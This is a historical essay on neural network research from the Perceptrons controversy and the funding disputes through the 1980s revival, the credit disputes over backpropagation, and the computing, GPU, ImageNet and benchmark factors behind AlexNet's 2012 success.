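Funding was part of the dispute from early on. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) admits that there was "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*, and that he and Minsky were partly driven by seeing money go to what they considered misleading applications of neural networks. Minsky recalled that perceptron researchers wanted funds for bigger machines when work on the existing ones didn't seem to be making progress.

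Rosenblatt's main backer, and perhaps his only one, was the Office of Naval Research. Marvin Denicoff, who worked there, said its typical grants in the 1960s were $40,000 or $50,000. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Defense Department's main sponsor of computing research, could give hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA backed symbolic AI, and by one estimate supplied about three quarters of American AI funding between 1964 and 1974. It also gave the leading symbolic groups, at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, access to large computers.

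The gap was large, but the exact amount of Rosenblatt's funding is uncertain. At a memorial in 1971, a Cornell colleague said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants only a few years earlier, before the money "melted like summer snow". This is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's numbers, but the colleague may also have been counting grants for Rosenblatt's other projects, which included experiments on memory in rats.

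It is also unclear whether more money would have saved the perceptron. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt through the navy and defended him, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time. From the mid-1960s the defence agencies also wanted quicker practical results, which Rosenblatt wasn't promising. He carried on, and his last perceptron project, Tobermory, was supposed to see, hear and speak. When he died in a boating accident in 1971, at 43, the field lost its best-known advocate.

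### How an open question came to look settled

By then hardly anyone in AI had a reason to correct the record. Widrow thought the book irrelevant to the more complicated networks his group had studied, but he was busy with antennas. Rosen's group now worked on symbolic AI. Block's review came closest to an official reply, but he could only promise future results, while symbolic AI had working programs and its own laboratories.

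Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the "official" version of the debate was a product of the rise of symbolic AI, whose proponents needed to justify their position. Some good evidence for this comes from 1976, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own. A reader who accepted this would have had no reason to look for neural networks.

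Minsky and Papert's descriptions of *Perceptrons* changed as neural networks came back into fashion. In a 1981 magazine profile, Minsky said that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that "our book put a stop to those". In 1988, Papert wrote that AI had "appropriated" the work as proof that neural nets were universally bad, when more than half of the book was about surprising things that perceptrons could do. He compared himself and Minsky to the huntsman sent to kill Snow White, who brings back a pig's heart instead. Papert's account is closer to what the book contains, but Minsky's earlier remark is probably a better guide to how the two men felt about its effect.

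### Where the work continued

Neural networks had largely left AI by 1970, but other fields were also interested in machines that learn. In Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh cites fellow historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek's view that pattern recognition was never really a branch of AI. Its researchers had formed a largely separate community since the 1950s, often in engineering schools, and did not need the approval of AI leaders such as Minsky to work on classifying signals. This fits what Haigh saw as a student at Manchester in the 1990s, where the neural network specialists in the AI group had backgrounds in electrical engineering and physics.

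Widrow, for example, left neural networks as a subject but was by any ordinary standard a very successful engineer. The training rule his group had developed for neural networks, least mean squares, turned out to be very good at cleaning up signals. At Bell Labs, Robert Lucky's team used adaptive filters to correct the distortion on telephone lines, which let a line carry about four times as much data. By Widrow's account, even the cheapest modems came to contain, in effect, a single artificial neuron. In 1986 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers gave Widrow its Alexander Graham Bell prize for contributions to telecommunications.

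Others kept both the subject and the mathematics, mostly by moving closer to psychology and brain research. Olazaran lists twelve researchers active in the 1970s, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, Christoph von der Malsburg in Germany, and James Anderson, Stephen Grossberg and Leon Cooper in the United States. Several studied memories that can recover a whole pattern from part of it. Cooper had won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on superconductivity. In the Soviet Union, Alexey Ivakhnenko's group in Kyiv had been training networks of several layers since the 1960s.

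Europe was more hospitable than America to computer models of the nervous system. James Lighthill's 1973 report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council led to cuts, mainly in robotics, but it treated these models as one of the three main parts of the field, on a par with symbolic AI and automation. It would have been hard to find an American report from that time that did the same.

This was a fair amount of activity for a supposedly dead field, but the researchers did not form a community. David Rumelhart, a psychologist who later led the revival, told Olazaran that they worked "pretty much in isolation" from each other and were not very visible to anyone else. Anderson agreed that people were doing similar things without knowing it. They had jobs, journals and colleagues, but in the 1970s they had little contact with each other.

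### The revival of the 1980s

In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organised a small meeting for some of these people in La Jolla, California. Two years later Rumelhart and others formed the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) group at the University of California, San Diego. Small meetings followed about once a year until 1984, and Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist who attended, remembered them as "a kind of revolutionary cell".

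The PDP group was well connected. It brought together longtime neural network researchers and psychologists from the symbolic tradition who had become dissatisfied with it. Rumelhart had taught courses on both *Perceptrons* and a book on symbolic AI that Minsky edited, and at the time he followed the symbolic approach. He later came to doubt it because he struggled to explain flexible, error-tolerant human thinking with symbolic structures. Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, was also a member.

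Feldman and his colleague Dana Ballard made one of the group's favourite arguments in 1982. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a person can recognise a face in a few hundred, so the brain must do this in about a hundred consecutive steps. The AI programs of the day took millions. The brain can manage with so few only if a great many neurons work at once. The argument gave psychologists a reason to doubt that the mind works like a conventional program, though it didn't show that artificial neural networks would succeed.

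Physicists came in by a different route. In 1982 John Hopfield, a physicist at Caltech and Bell Labs, described a network in which every unit is either on or off and each connection works equally in both directions. Write $s_i$ for the state of unit $i$, either +1 or −1, and $w_{ij}$ for the weight between units $i$ and $j$. Hopfield gave the whole network an energy,

$$E = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j ,$$

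and let a unit change its state only if this lowered the energy. The network therefore always settles down. If the weights make the stored memories into low points, a damaged version of a memory will usually slide back to the complete one. Physicists knew this kind of mathematics from the study of magnets, so they could contribute without first learning much AI.

The 1986 backpropagation paper and the PDP group's two books, published the same year, then answered the judgement that multilayer networks were sterile. The group demonstrated, among other things, a small network that learned exclusive-or. Papert was unimpressed because the network had needed 2,232 repetitions to learn a task with only four possible cases. He asked whether it was more striking that the network learned at all or that it learned so laboriously. He had a point about speed, and no one could yet know how such networks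 would perform on large problems. But his objection was now that learning was slow, whereas the 1969 criticism was popularly remembered as showing that it was impossible.

The field then grew fast. A meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985 had 60 participants. One at Snowbird, Utah, the next year had 160, and the organisers turned people away. Widrow went to Snowbird, where nobody recognised him until a speaker mentioned his 1963 work and he put up his hand. In June 1987 about 1,500 people came to a conference in San Diego, along with 25 companies selling neural network products. By December 1990 an estimated 300 companies worldwide were selling them.

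ARPA, by now called DARPA, also changed its mind. It started a study of neural networks in October 1987 and put Widrow in charge. The study led to a proposal for a programme of $390 million over eight years, or about $49 million a year. Jasper Lupo, the official who had sponsored the study, said he believed the technology was "more important than the atom bomb". DARPA approved $33 million over 28 months, about $14 million a year. This was a cautious investment by the agency's standards, but still substantial support for a field described as isolated.

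Two management researchers at MIT, Michel Rappa and Koenraad Debackere, estimated that the number of people publishing on neural networks rose from about 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. When they surveyed 700 of these researchers in 1990, 34% had come from electrical engineering, 19% from the physical sciences and 18% from computer science. Only about 5% had come from psychology and cognitive science, although psychologists had done much to start the revival. Most neural network researchers were therefore outsiders to computer science, but many came from established disciplines such as electrical engineering and physics.

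Neural network research was not marginal between 1986 and 1990, which shortens the time for which anyone had to persist without support. But the support in those years is little evidence of how isolated researchers were in the lean periods before and after. Three quarters of the people in Rappa and Debackere's survey had arrived since 1984, and people who join a subject when it is fashionable may leave when the fashion changes. The boom did leave the field with its own societies, journals and conference, none of which had existed for Rosenblatt. Hinton and LeCun could still attend the conference, NIPS, after most of the newcomers had gone.

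### Two camps in the citation record

Citations offer a check on all these recollections. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), the French version of the study that grouped authors by how often papers cited them together, places Rumelhart, LeCun and Hinton at the centre of one cluster. The other cluster includes Minsky, Newell, Simon and John McCarthy, who gave AI its name.

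Vladimir Vapnik, who developed support vector machines, and the statistician Leo Breiman are both in Hinton's cluster, though their methods competed with neural networks for much of the second lean period. Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, philosophers famous for attacking symbolic AI, are in Minsky's. The clusters therefore show who took part in the same conversation, whether or not they agreed. The clearest division was over whether machines should learn from data or be given knowledge, and the statisticians agreed with Hinton that they should learn from data.

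More surprisingly, the same study finds that neural networks were clearly ahead again from the mid-1990s, when the second lean period began. Symbolic AI had led since the early 1960s. Cardon and colleagues' finding is compatible with a lean period because the study covers publications in every discipline, and engineers, chemists and others kept using neural networks as a practical tool after machine learning specialists had lost interest. Hinton and LeCun remember a painful loss of standing among the people whose opinion mattered most to them. It affected who got hired, but it was much narrower than rejection by science as a whole.

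The maps are good evidence that there were two literatures, but not that the researchers in either one felt they belonged to it. Two people can appear in the same cluster without having met. The clusters also partly reflect how recent authors divide up the past, because Cardon and colleagues collected the data in February 2018, when a great many deep learning papers had already been published.

By the end of the second lean period, the separation between machine learning specialists and mainstream AI had become partly voluntary. In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, chair of the main European AI conference, invited machine learning specialists to join its programme committee, but few were interested, according to Communications of the ACM.

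### The dispute over credit

If the pioneers were less isolated than the story says, other researchers may deserve more of the credit. Schmidhuber has argued this for years, in his critique of the "deep learning conspiracy" and in several later essays. He thinks the credit for inventing a method should go to its inventor, and that people who popularize it should get credit only for that. In his view, Hinton, LeCun and Bengio have often received credit for both.

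Four of his cases show how strong the argument is, and where it is weaker.

- **Ivakhnenko** published a method for training networks of several layers in 1965, with Valentin Lapa. It added one layer at a time, fitted each unit to the data by regression, and used separate data to discard the units that did not help. By 1971 he had described a network with eight layers. This is a clear case of deep learning before the name, though it did not use backpropagation.
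- **Amari** proposed training multilayer networks by small corrections to reduce the error in 1967. In 1972 he also described a network that could learn to store patterns much as Hopfield's did ten years later.
- **Seppo Linnainmaa**, a Finnish student, set out the efficient backward calculation at the heart of backpropagation in his master's thesis in 1970. He used it to study how rounding errors build up in a computation, and did not mention neural networks.
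- **Fukushima** introduced the neocognitron around 1980, a network for recognising images in which layers that detect features alternate with layers that tolerate shifts in their position. LeCun's convolutional networks have much the same architecture, but LeCun trained them with backpropagation, which Fukushima did not use.

Control engineers also have a claim to backpropagation. Arthur Bryson and Yu-Chi Ho published a similar calculation in 1969, and LeCun wrote in 1988 that some work on optimal control from the late 1950s was so close to backpropagation that one could credit it with the discovery. Robert Hecht-Nielsen, who wrote a textbook on neural networks, thought that nobody had yet found the earliest version. So LeCun, at least, was discussing the precedents long before Schmidhuber accused him, although short histories in popular articles rarely mention them.

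In a public exchange in 2020, Hinton replied that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation. He said that Rumelhart had come up with it independently, that others had done so earlier, and that the 1986 paper did not cite some of them because he and his coauthors did not know about them. Hinton does claim to have shown that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which is why people took it up. The family-tree network in the 1986 paper supports this claim.

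Olazaran takes the same side for a historian's reason, which is that earlier work resembling backpropagation helps explain its development only if someone used that work. By this standard, Linnainmaa matters little to the revival, since the PDP group did not learn the method from him, and Fukushima matters a great deal. Schmidhuber could fairly answer that a scientist deserves credit for a discovery even if other people failed to read about it. Both are right, because influence and credit are separate questions. On the narrower question of who invented what, Schmidhuber has the better argument in most of these cases.

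The long list of inventors also complicates the story of isolation. If people in Kyiv, Tokyo, Helsinki and California arrived at related ideas within about 20 years, the ideas were evidently within reach of anyone with the right mathematics, though few people knew that they belonged together.

### Outsiders to what?

On balance, the pioneers were outsiders to the leading AI departments but, with a few exceptions, not to science. An outsider to AI could even work at the same university as a leading AI group. Grossberg was a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, while Minsky and Papert were there, and recalled their "intellectual indifference and political hostility" to his work on neural networks.

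Paul Werbos is the strongest exception. As a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Harvard in the early 1970s, he worked out a form of backpropagation and saw that it could train multilayer perceptrons. His committee was doubtful and sent him to find someone reputable, so he took the idea to Minsky. By Werbos's account, Minsky told him it was not promising. Minsky also remembered the idea, and told Olazaran he had considered it impractical because it learned slowly and might get stuck. Harvard eventually accepted a thesis from Werbos in 1974 that applied the method to political forecasting and made only a few remarks about neural networks.

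Werbos tried again in 1981, when he asked the mathematician Charles Smith to support a project on training multilayer networks. Werbos says Smith thought the idea could work but told him he was the wrong person to do it because he was a civil servant. Smith later helped to fund the PDP group to do what Werbos considered the same work. This is Werbos's own recollection of a disappointment, and Rumelhart's group did produce much better demonstrations than he had. But Werbos had the method more than ten years before the 1986 paper. Unlike Rumelhart and Hinton, he had no research group and no standing in a neighbouring field, which probably held him back more than any theorem in *Perceptrons* did.

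## The view that computing power and data decided the outcome

Werbos had a form of backpropagation by 1974, and in 1989 LeCun's group at Bell Labs used the method to train a network that read handwritten digits. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, had much the same design as that network. If the main ideas were in place by 1989, the simplest explanation for the 23-year delay is that nobody yet had fast enough computers or enough labelled examples.

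The people who built AlexNet agree. In a prologue to the reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017) write that many researchers wrongly concluded that deep networks were too difficult to train from random weights, when "they needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation". LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, gives more reasons for the decline in the mid-1990s: computers were slow, few applications justified the cost of a large labelled dataset, neural network software took a lot of work to write, and many institutions were reluctant to release theirs. This explanation suits people who defended neural networks throughout, because it means they were right but early. But it is also a claim about amounts of data and computation, so it is easier to check than people's recollections.

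### From 7,291 digits to 1.2 million photographs

The digit network in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) had 9,760 adjustable weights. In a companion paper, Le Cun, Boser and colleagues report 7,291 handwritten digits for training and 2,007 for testing. Training took three days on a SUN-4/260 workstation with a 16.67 MHz processor and 64 megabytes of memory, according to Creative Strategies' *Robots That See, Part 1*.

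| | Digit network, 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 9,760 | about 60 million | 6,000 |
| Training images | 7,291 | about 1.2 million | 165 |
| Numbers describing each image | 256 | 150,528 | 590 |
| Passes through the images | 23 | about 90 | 4 |
| Multiplications per image | about 64,000 | about 724 million | 11,000 |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days | 2 |

The total of 724 million multiplications follows from the layer sizes in the AlexNet paper. The first layer, for instance, applies 96 filters at 55 × 55 positions, which gives 290,400 outputs. Each output needs 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 multiplications, so this layer needs about 105 million. The other seven layers need about 619 million in total.

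The training times are similar because both groups stopped at about the same limit of patience. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the memory on their GPUs and the training time they would tolerate were the main limits on the network's size. To estimate how long AlexNet would have taken in 1989, one can scale up the three days by the total number of multiplications:

$$3 \text{ days} \times \frac{724{,}000{,}000 \times 1{,}200{,}000 \times 90}{64{,}000 \times 7{,}291 \times 23} \approx 22 \text{ million days},$$

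or about 60,000 years.

Processor speeds give a lower estimate. According to LeCun, workstations of the late 1980s could do close to a million multiplications a second, each with an addition. Passing corrections back through a network takes roughly twice as much computation as producing its output, so training needs about three times 724 million multiplications per image. At a million a second, the whole run would take about 7,400 years. The two estimates differ by a factor of eight, probably because the 1989 program ran well below the machine's top speed.

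The workstation could not have started training AlexNet. The network's weights alone fill about 240 megabytes at the usual precision, nearly four times the machine's memory. The training images, reduced to 256 by 256 pixels and stored uncompressed, fill about 236 gigabytes, and the machine had two disks of one gigabyte each.

Waiting a few years would not have helped much either. By LeCun's figures, the typical workstation of the mid-1990s would have needed about 1,500 years to train AlexNet, so researchers could not have produced it in 1995, however persistent they were. Ordinary processors became about a thousand times faster between 1980 and 2010. Even if all of that gain had come after 1989, it would only have cut the 7,400 years to about seven. Two GPUs then reduced the time to less than a week.

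Researchers in 1989 still lacked some useful ideas. In 2022 a programmer rebuilt the digit network and trained it on similar digits, since the original set seems to have been lost. With the old methods, it misread about 4.1% of the test digits. Later techniques cut this to 1.6% on the same number of training images, while the old methods with seven times as many images cut it to 2.7%. The later techniques would have increased the original training time from three days to about twelve, so the 1989 workstation could have run them.

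### Two arguments about computing power

Sutton and Hooker both attribute the success of AI methods to computing, but their arguments differ. Rich Sutton is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers build their understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first, but the gains level off. As computing gets cheaper, a method based on search or learning overtakes theirs.

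A chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

Sara Hooker, then at Google, argues instead in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that an idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. She calls this the hardware lottery. Her main example is neural networks, which lost because they did not suit the available hardware and software, and won when the hardware changed.

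She explains that most of the work in a neural network is multiplying large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result is a separate sum, so a machine could compute thousands of them at once. An ordinary processor computes only a few at a time and fetches the numbers from memory through a narrow channel, so it spends much of its time waiting for them. A GPU has hundreds of small processors because a game has to work out the colours of many parts of the screen at once, and this design happens to suit neural networks very well.

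Software also favoured the rivals of neural networks. AI students had to learn LISP or Prolog, which were good for logic but clumsy for neural networks, and several of the special-purpose computers of the 1980s suited the same kind of program. Some companies did build chips for neural networks. One from Bell Labs ran a trained network about 500 times faster than the best workstations, but the group dropped it in favour of software on more flexible chips. LeCun says GPUs later succeeded because they were widely available, general-purpose and easy to program. It seems that hardware had to be cheap and convenient as well as fast.

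Sutton focuses on how much calculation a method can use, and Hooker on which kinds of calculation the available hardware can do efficiently. If video games had needed chips that were good at following chains of logical rules, Sutton's view implies that learning would still have won in the long run, while Hooker's implies that symbolic AI might have won and that researchers might now consider its success inevitable.

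Sutton's argument fits the defeat of symbolic AI and of hand-designed vision programs, but it explains less well why support vector machines lost, since they also learn from data by a general method. Even AlexNet relied on some human knowledge. Its creators wrote that ImageNet was too small to specify the whole problem, so their model "should also have lots of prior knowledge". Convolution, for example, builds in the assumption that a useful pattern may appear anywhere in an image. Sutton accepts convolution as one of the few assumptions that survived, so his lesson is best read as advice to build in less human knowledge. His message was popular by 2019. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply published about a week after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks noted that it matched the thinking of many newcomers to AI.

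Hooker's argument is harder to test because, as she admits, it is difficult to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. She worries more about the future, because companies now design chips around methods that are already dominant. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) makes the same point about transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Chips that suit transformers best may lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, even if these would be better in the long run.

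### How neural networks came to run on GPUs

The move to GPUs took about eight years and involved several groups. Hooker cites work from as early as 2004, and a Microsoft group put a convolutional network on a GPU in 2006. Raschka explains in *Machine Learning FAQ* that these early programs had the network's design mostly fixed in the code and could not update the weights after each image. *Performance and Scalability of GPU-Based Convolutional Neural Networks* reports speedups of 2 to 24 times over an ordinary processor, which were modest by later standards.

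In 2006 the chip company Nvidia announced CUDA, a platform for running non-graphics calculations on its graphics chips. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had in mind tasks such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Understanding AI describes CUDA's poor start. Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70% by the end of 2008, and CUDA downloads peaked in 2009 and then declined for three years. After recommending Nvidia's cards at NIPS, Hinton asked the company for a free one, and it refused. Nvidia was therefore not trying to revive neural networks, which supports Hooker's description of the GPU as a fluke.

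In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) explained how to use graphics cards well. They found that multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers took about 20 milliseconds, but the calculation itself took only 0.5% of this time. Moving the numbers on and off the card took the rest. They therefore kept the weights on the card throughout training and sent the examples over in large batches.

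They tried this on restricted Boltzmann machines, the building blocks of Hinton's layer-by-layer method. For one with 45 million weights, the GPU processed a million examples in 29 minutes, while an ordinary dual-core processor took more than a day. Across networks of different sizes, the GPU was 12 to 72 times faster. Training a network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks.

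That network was larger than AlexNet and came three years earlier. Its main achievement was speed, however, and it learned from unlabelled patches of natural images. So by 2009 a university group could train a network of the necessary size, but this changed few minds in computer vision.

The Lugano group used GPUs to train convolutional networks, the kind that eventually won. In February 2011, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues released *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, which described a flexible program for training these networks on labelled images. The conference version, *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification*, reports that training took days instead of months. The group used four gaming cards, including two GTX 580s, the model AlexNet later ran on.

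The results were the best published on three standard image sets. On CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky introduced in 2009, the error was 19.5%, against 20.4% for the previous best. The paper also pointed out that plain backpropagation could train deep networks, "contrary to common belief". A year later, in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reported that their networks matched people at recognising digits and traffic signs.

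This is a strong claim to priority over AlexNet. The AlexNet paper cites the Lugano work and describes its two-card design as somewhat similar. The main difference was the size of the task. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. Many computer vision researchers considered such datasets toys and did not expect results on them to carry over to ordinary photographs.

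### How Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet

A test on ordinary photographs needed a much larger dataset. As a doctoral student, Fei-Fei Li had made a dataset called Caltech 101, with 9,000 images in 101 categories, and noticed that programs did better with larger and more varied sets. When she arrived at Princeton in 2007, she was thinking about an estimate by Irving Biederman, a vision scientist, that people recognise about 30,000 kinds of object. She wanted a dataset that covered nearly all of them.

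She took her categories from WordNet, a database of 140,000 English words. She excluded verbs, adjectives and abstract nouns, which left about 22,000 kinds of thing. Her team would search the web for pictures of each and have people check them. She planned to hire Princeton undergraduates, but she and her student Jia Deng worked out that this would take more than 18 years.

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, reduced this to about two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images in the final set, making at least 42 million judgements, or nearly 58,000 a day. Li writes that the work kept her laboratory "on the knife-edge of our finances". In 1989 the data was as unattainable as the computing power, because there was no web to supply the photographs and no online workforce to check them.

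Colleagues advised Li against the project. One mentor told her she had taken the idea too far and added, "The trick is to grow with your field." When she presented ImageNet at a computer vision conference in 2009, the organisers assigned it to a poster session instead of a talk. The first ImageNet competition, in 2010, had 11 teams and used a reduced set of 1,000 categories. The winners in the first two years used support vector machines and improved little on earlier work, and Li began to wonder whether her bet on a large dataset had failed.

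Li's role complicates the idea that outsiders revived neural networks. Her unpopular idea was about data, and she built the dataset to improve computer vision in general. Yet in their 2017 epilogue, the AlexNet team called the dataset the "essential missing ingredient". A history that concentrates on the neural network minority leaves out her contribution.

### What was new in AlexNet

AlexNet's error in the 2012 competition was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. A program could give five guesses per image, and the judges counted an error only if none was right. On 150,000 test images, AlexNet got about 16,000 more right than the runner-up. The 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the competition's images had an error of 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

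Most of the network's parts already existed. The convolutional design came from Fukushima and LeCun, and rectified units came from a 2010 paper by Vinod Nair and Hinton. In a smaller test, a network with rectified units reached a given error rate six times faster than one with the older S-shaped units. The team said it could not have experimented with such large networks without rectified units.

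The team also had to keep the network from memorising its training images. It had about 50 weights for every image, compared with 1.3 in the digit network. Each label, one of 1,000, gave about ten bits of information, so all the labels together supplied only about 12 million bits for setting 60 million weights. The team trained on random crops of the images and their mirror images, an established technique without which it would have had to use a much smaller network. It also used dropout, which Hinton's laboratory had introduced a few months earlier. During training, dropout switches off each unit in certain layers at random half the time, so that no unit can depend on particular others.

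AlexNet's main new elements were Krizhevsky's fast GPU code, a way to split the network across two cards, and a step that made neighbouring units compete. Splitting the network allowed it to be larger, which lowered the error by 1.2 percentage points. Competition between units lowered it by another 1.2, and a change to how the network summarised neighbouring positions lowered it by 0.3. Even if these gains simply add up, they total 2.7 points, while AlexNet beat its best rival by 8.7 points on the 2010 test images, where comparison is easiest.

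Much of the lead therefore came from making an old design larger. But the larger size was useful only because of rectified units and dropout, which were at most two years old and came from the same laboratory, so the claim that everything important existed by 1989 is too strong.

### Whether other methods could have used the same scale

Every team in the competition had the same 1.2 million images, so the results partly test whether other methods gained less from scale. On the 2010 test images, the best rival error rate fell from 28.2% at the competition to 25.7% in later work, while AlexNet reached 17.0%. The rivals summarised each photograph with hand-designed measurements, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and typically trained only the last stage, whereas AlexNet trained all eight of its layers. More data could improve the rivals' last stage but not their measurements,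 which were fixed in advance.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that deep learning took over because it "uniquely benefited" from large datasets and faster computing, not because of any major intellectual advance. They are right that no great theoretical discovery came in 2012. But the ability to keep improving with more data is a strength in a method, and the people who designed networks with this ability deserve some credit for it.

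Scale had not always favoured neural networks. Raina and colleagues noted in 2009 that simple, classical models sometimes beat newer, more complex ones in language modelling and spelling correction, because researchers could train the simple ones on far more text. The spread of multicore processors also helped rival methods. A program can train a linear support vector machine by giving each core a share of the examples and adding up the results. The usual training methods for neural networks change the weights after each small batch of examples, so each step has to wait for the one before. A GPU speeds up training by dividing up the calculations within a step.

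Raina and colleagues also ran a different method, sparse coding, on the same kind of card. Sparse coding describes each image as a combination of a few patterns from a learned collection, and a version of it won the 2010 ImageNet competition. On the card, sparse coding ran 5 to 15 times faster than before, while the neural networks ran up to 72 times faster. This is fairly direct evidence for Hooker's argument, since the same hardware sped up one method much more than the other. The comparison is rough, because the researchers had to redesign the sparse coding program and someone else might have found a better design.

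GPUs were not strictly necessary either. In mid-2012, before AlexNet's victory, Google trained a large network on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* commented that week that the project had gone well beyond earlier results "just by throwing more computation at the problem". A year later another group did the same task with a few GPUs (four, according to Hooker). A rich company could have revived neural networks without GPUs, but Hinton's students could not have afforded to.

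### Why the Toronto group was first

Almost anyone could get the hardware and the data. ImageNet's organisers wanted people to use the images, and the graphics cards were ordinary products for gamers. The team used two cards, but a smaller version of AlexNet on a single card would still have beaten every rival comfortably. It took slightly longer to train, and its error was about 1.2 points higher. The Lugano group was already using GTX 580s in 2011, so someone could in principle have won that year's competition with a neural network.

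Most computer vision researchers assumed that a network could not learn to recognise objects from labelled pictures alone, so they had no reason to spend months writing GPU code for one. Many also lacked the skill. LeCun says that research in the field had been limited to what was easy to write in Matlab, a popular program for mathematical work. The Lugano group described improving GPU code by hand as slow and prone to error.

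In Toronto, Krizhevsky had been training networks on small images since at least 2009, and the laboratory used CUDA for speech recognition that year. He and Sutskever could also learn about dropout and rectified units from the people who had worked on them.

Without the Toronto group, the breakthrough would probably have come within two or three years. The Lugano group had the right kind of network and the right GPUs, and mainly needed to attempt a larger task. LeCun's laboratory had record results in detecting pedestrians and dividing images into objects, though he says the field largely ignored them. Google had the money and was already interested. GPUs were also getting faster every year, which made it easier for a less skilled programmer to do what Krizhevsky had done.

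But all of these groups depended on people who had worked on neural networks before they were popular. Ng, an early member of the CIFAR programme, worked on the Google project, as did Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who had published with LeCun. If everyone who had kept training neural networks since the 1990s had given up, the gaming cards and the photographs would still have existed in 2012, but computer vision researchers would have had to rediscover convolutional networks, and the delay could have been much longer.

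## The view that public benchmarks let an unpopular method win

By about 2010 the chips and the photographs existed, but most computer vision researchers still distrusted neural networks. Koch and Peterson, who study the sociology of science, argue that benchmarks made it possible to persuade these researchers. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) defines a benchmark as the combination of a prediction problem, a standard dataset with separate training and test examples, a measure of success, and a public ranking.

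Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including officials who brought benchmarks into AI and some of the first researchers to compete on them. In their account, AI before the late 1980s relied on what they call organic evaluation, in which peers judged work by its originality, elegance and usefulness, and took years to agree, if they ever did. Benchmarks introduced formal evaluation, based on a single number. After that, critics could no longer dismiss a method on grounds of taste if it had the best score.

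### Why funders wanted a score

From the 1960s to the 1980s, DARPA gave researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon two or three million dollars a year with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results. According to a history the agency commissioned, they relied on "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at meetings, because the researchers avoided embarrassing each other in front of the managers.

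Speech recognition had a particularly bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive who had supervised the development of the transistor, compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the head of IBM's speech group, explains that Pierce objected mainly to the field's methods, because people built elaborate systems that failed in obscure ways and learned nothing definite from them. Most American companies and universities then gave up on general speech recognition or restricted themselves to very small vocabularies.

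Jelinek's group, which started in 1972, got around the complaint by comparing algorithms on fixed training and test data and scoring them automatically. DARPA extended this to competing laboratories in the mid-1980s, under Allen Sears and then Charles Wayne. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that no other kind of programme could have been funded at the time, at least in America. The scores were therefore meant to reassure sceptical funders at least as much as to settle scientific arguments.

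### How the DARPA speech tests worked

Only Carnegie Mellon and BBN, a research company in Massachusetts, took part in the first test, in March 1987. The task was to transcribe spoken questions and commands about naval operations, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of the workshop where the laboratories reported their results, sets out the rules. The National Bureau of Standards chose 100 recorded sentences for programs trained on one person's voice and another 100 for programs meant to understand anyone, and sent them out in the last week of February. The laboratories could train on other recordings but could not tune their programs on the test sentences. They had to report the share of words and the share of whole sentences that their programs got right.

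Carnegie Mellon's program relied heavily on what its designers knew about speech. Its dictionary came from more than 150 rules about how pronunciation varies, one of which allowed "Columbia" to have either three or four syllables. BBN's program, BYBLOS, used hidden Markov models, which treat each speech sound as a short series of hidden states. Each state has a certain probability of producing a given acoustic measurement and a certain probability of leading to another state. Training estimates these probabilities from recordings and needs only a transcript of the words, with no labels for the individual sounds. Write $X$ for the recorded sound and $W$ for a sequence of words. The program then looks for

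$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(X \mid W)\, P(W),$$

where the first term is the probability of the sound given the words and the second is the probability of those words in that order. Linguists had derided this approach as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, one of the BBN researchers.

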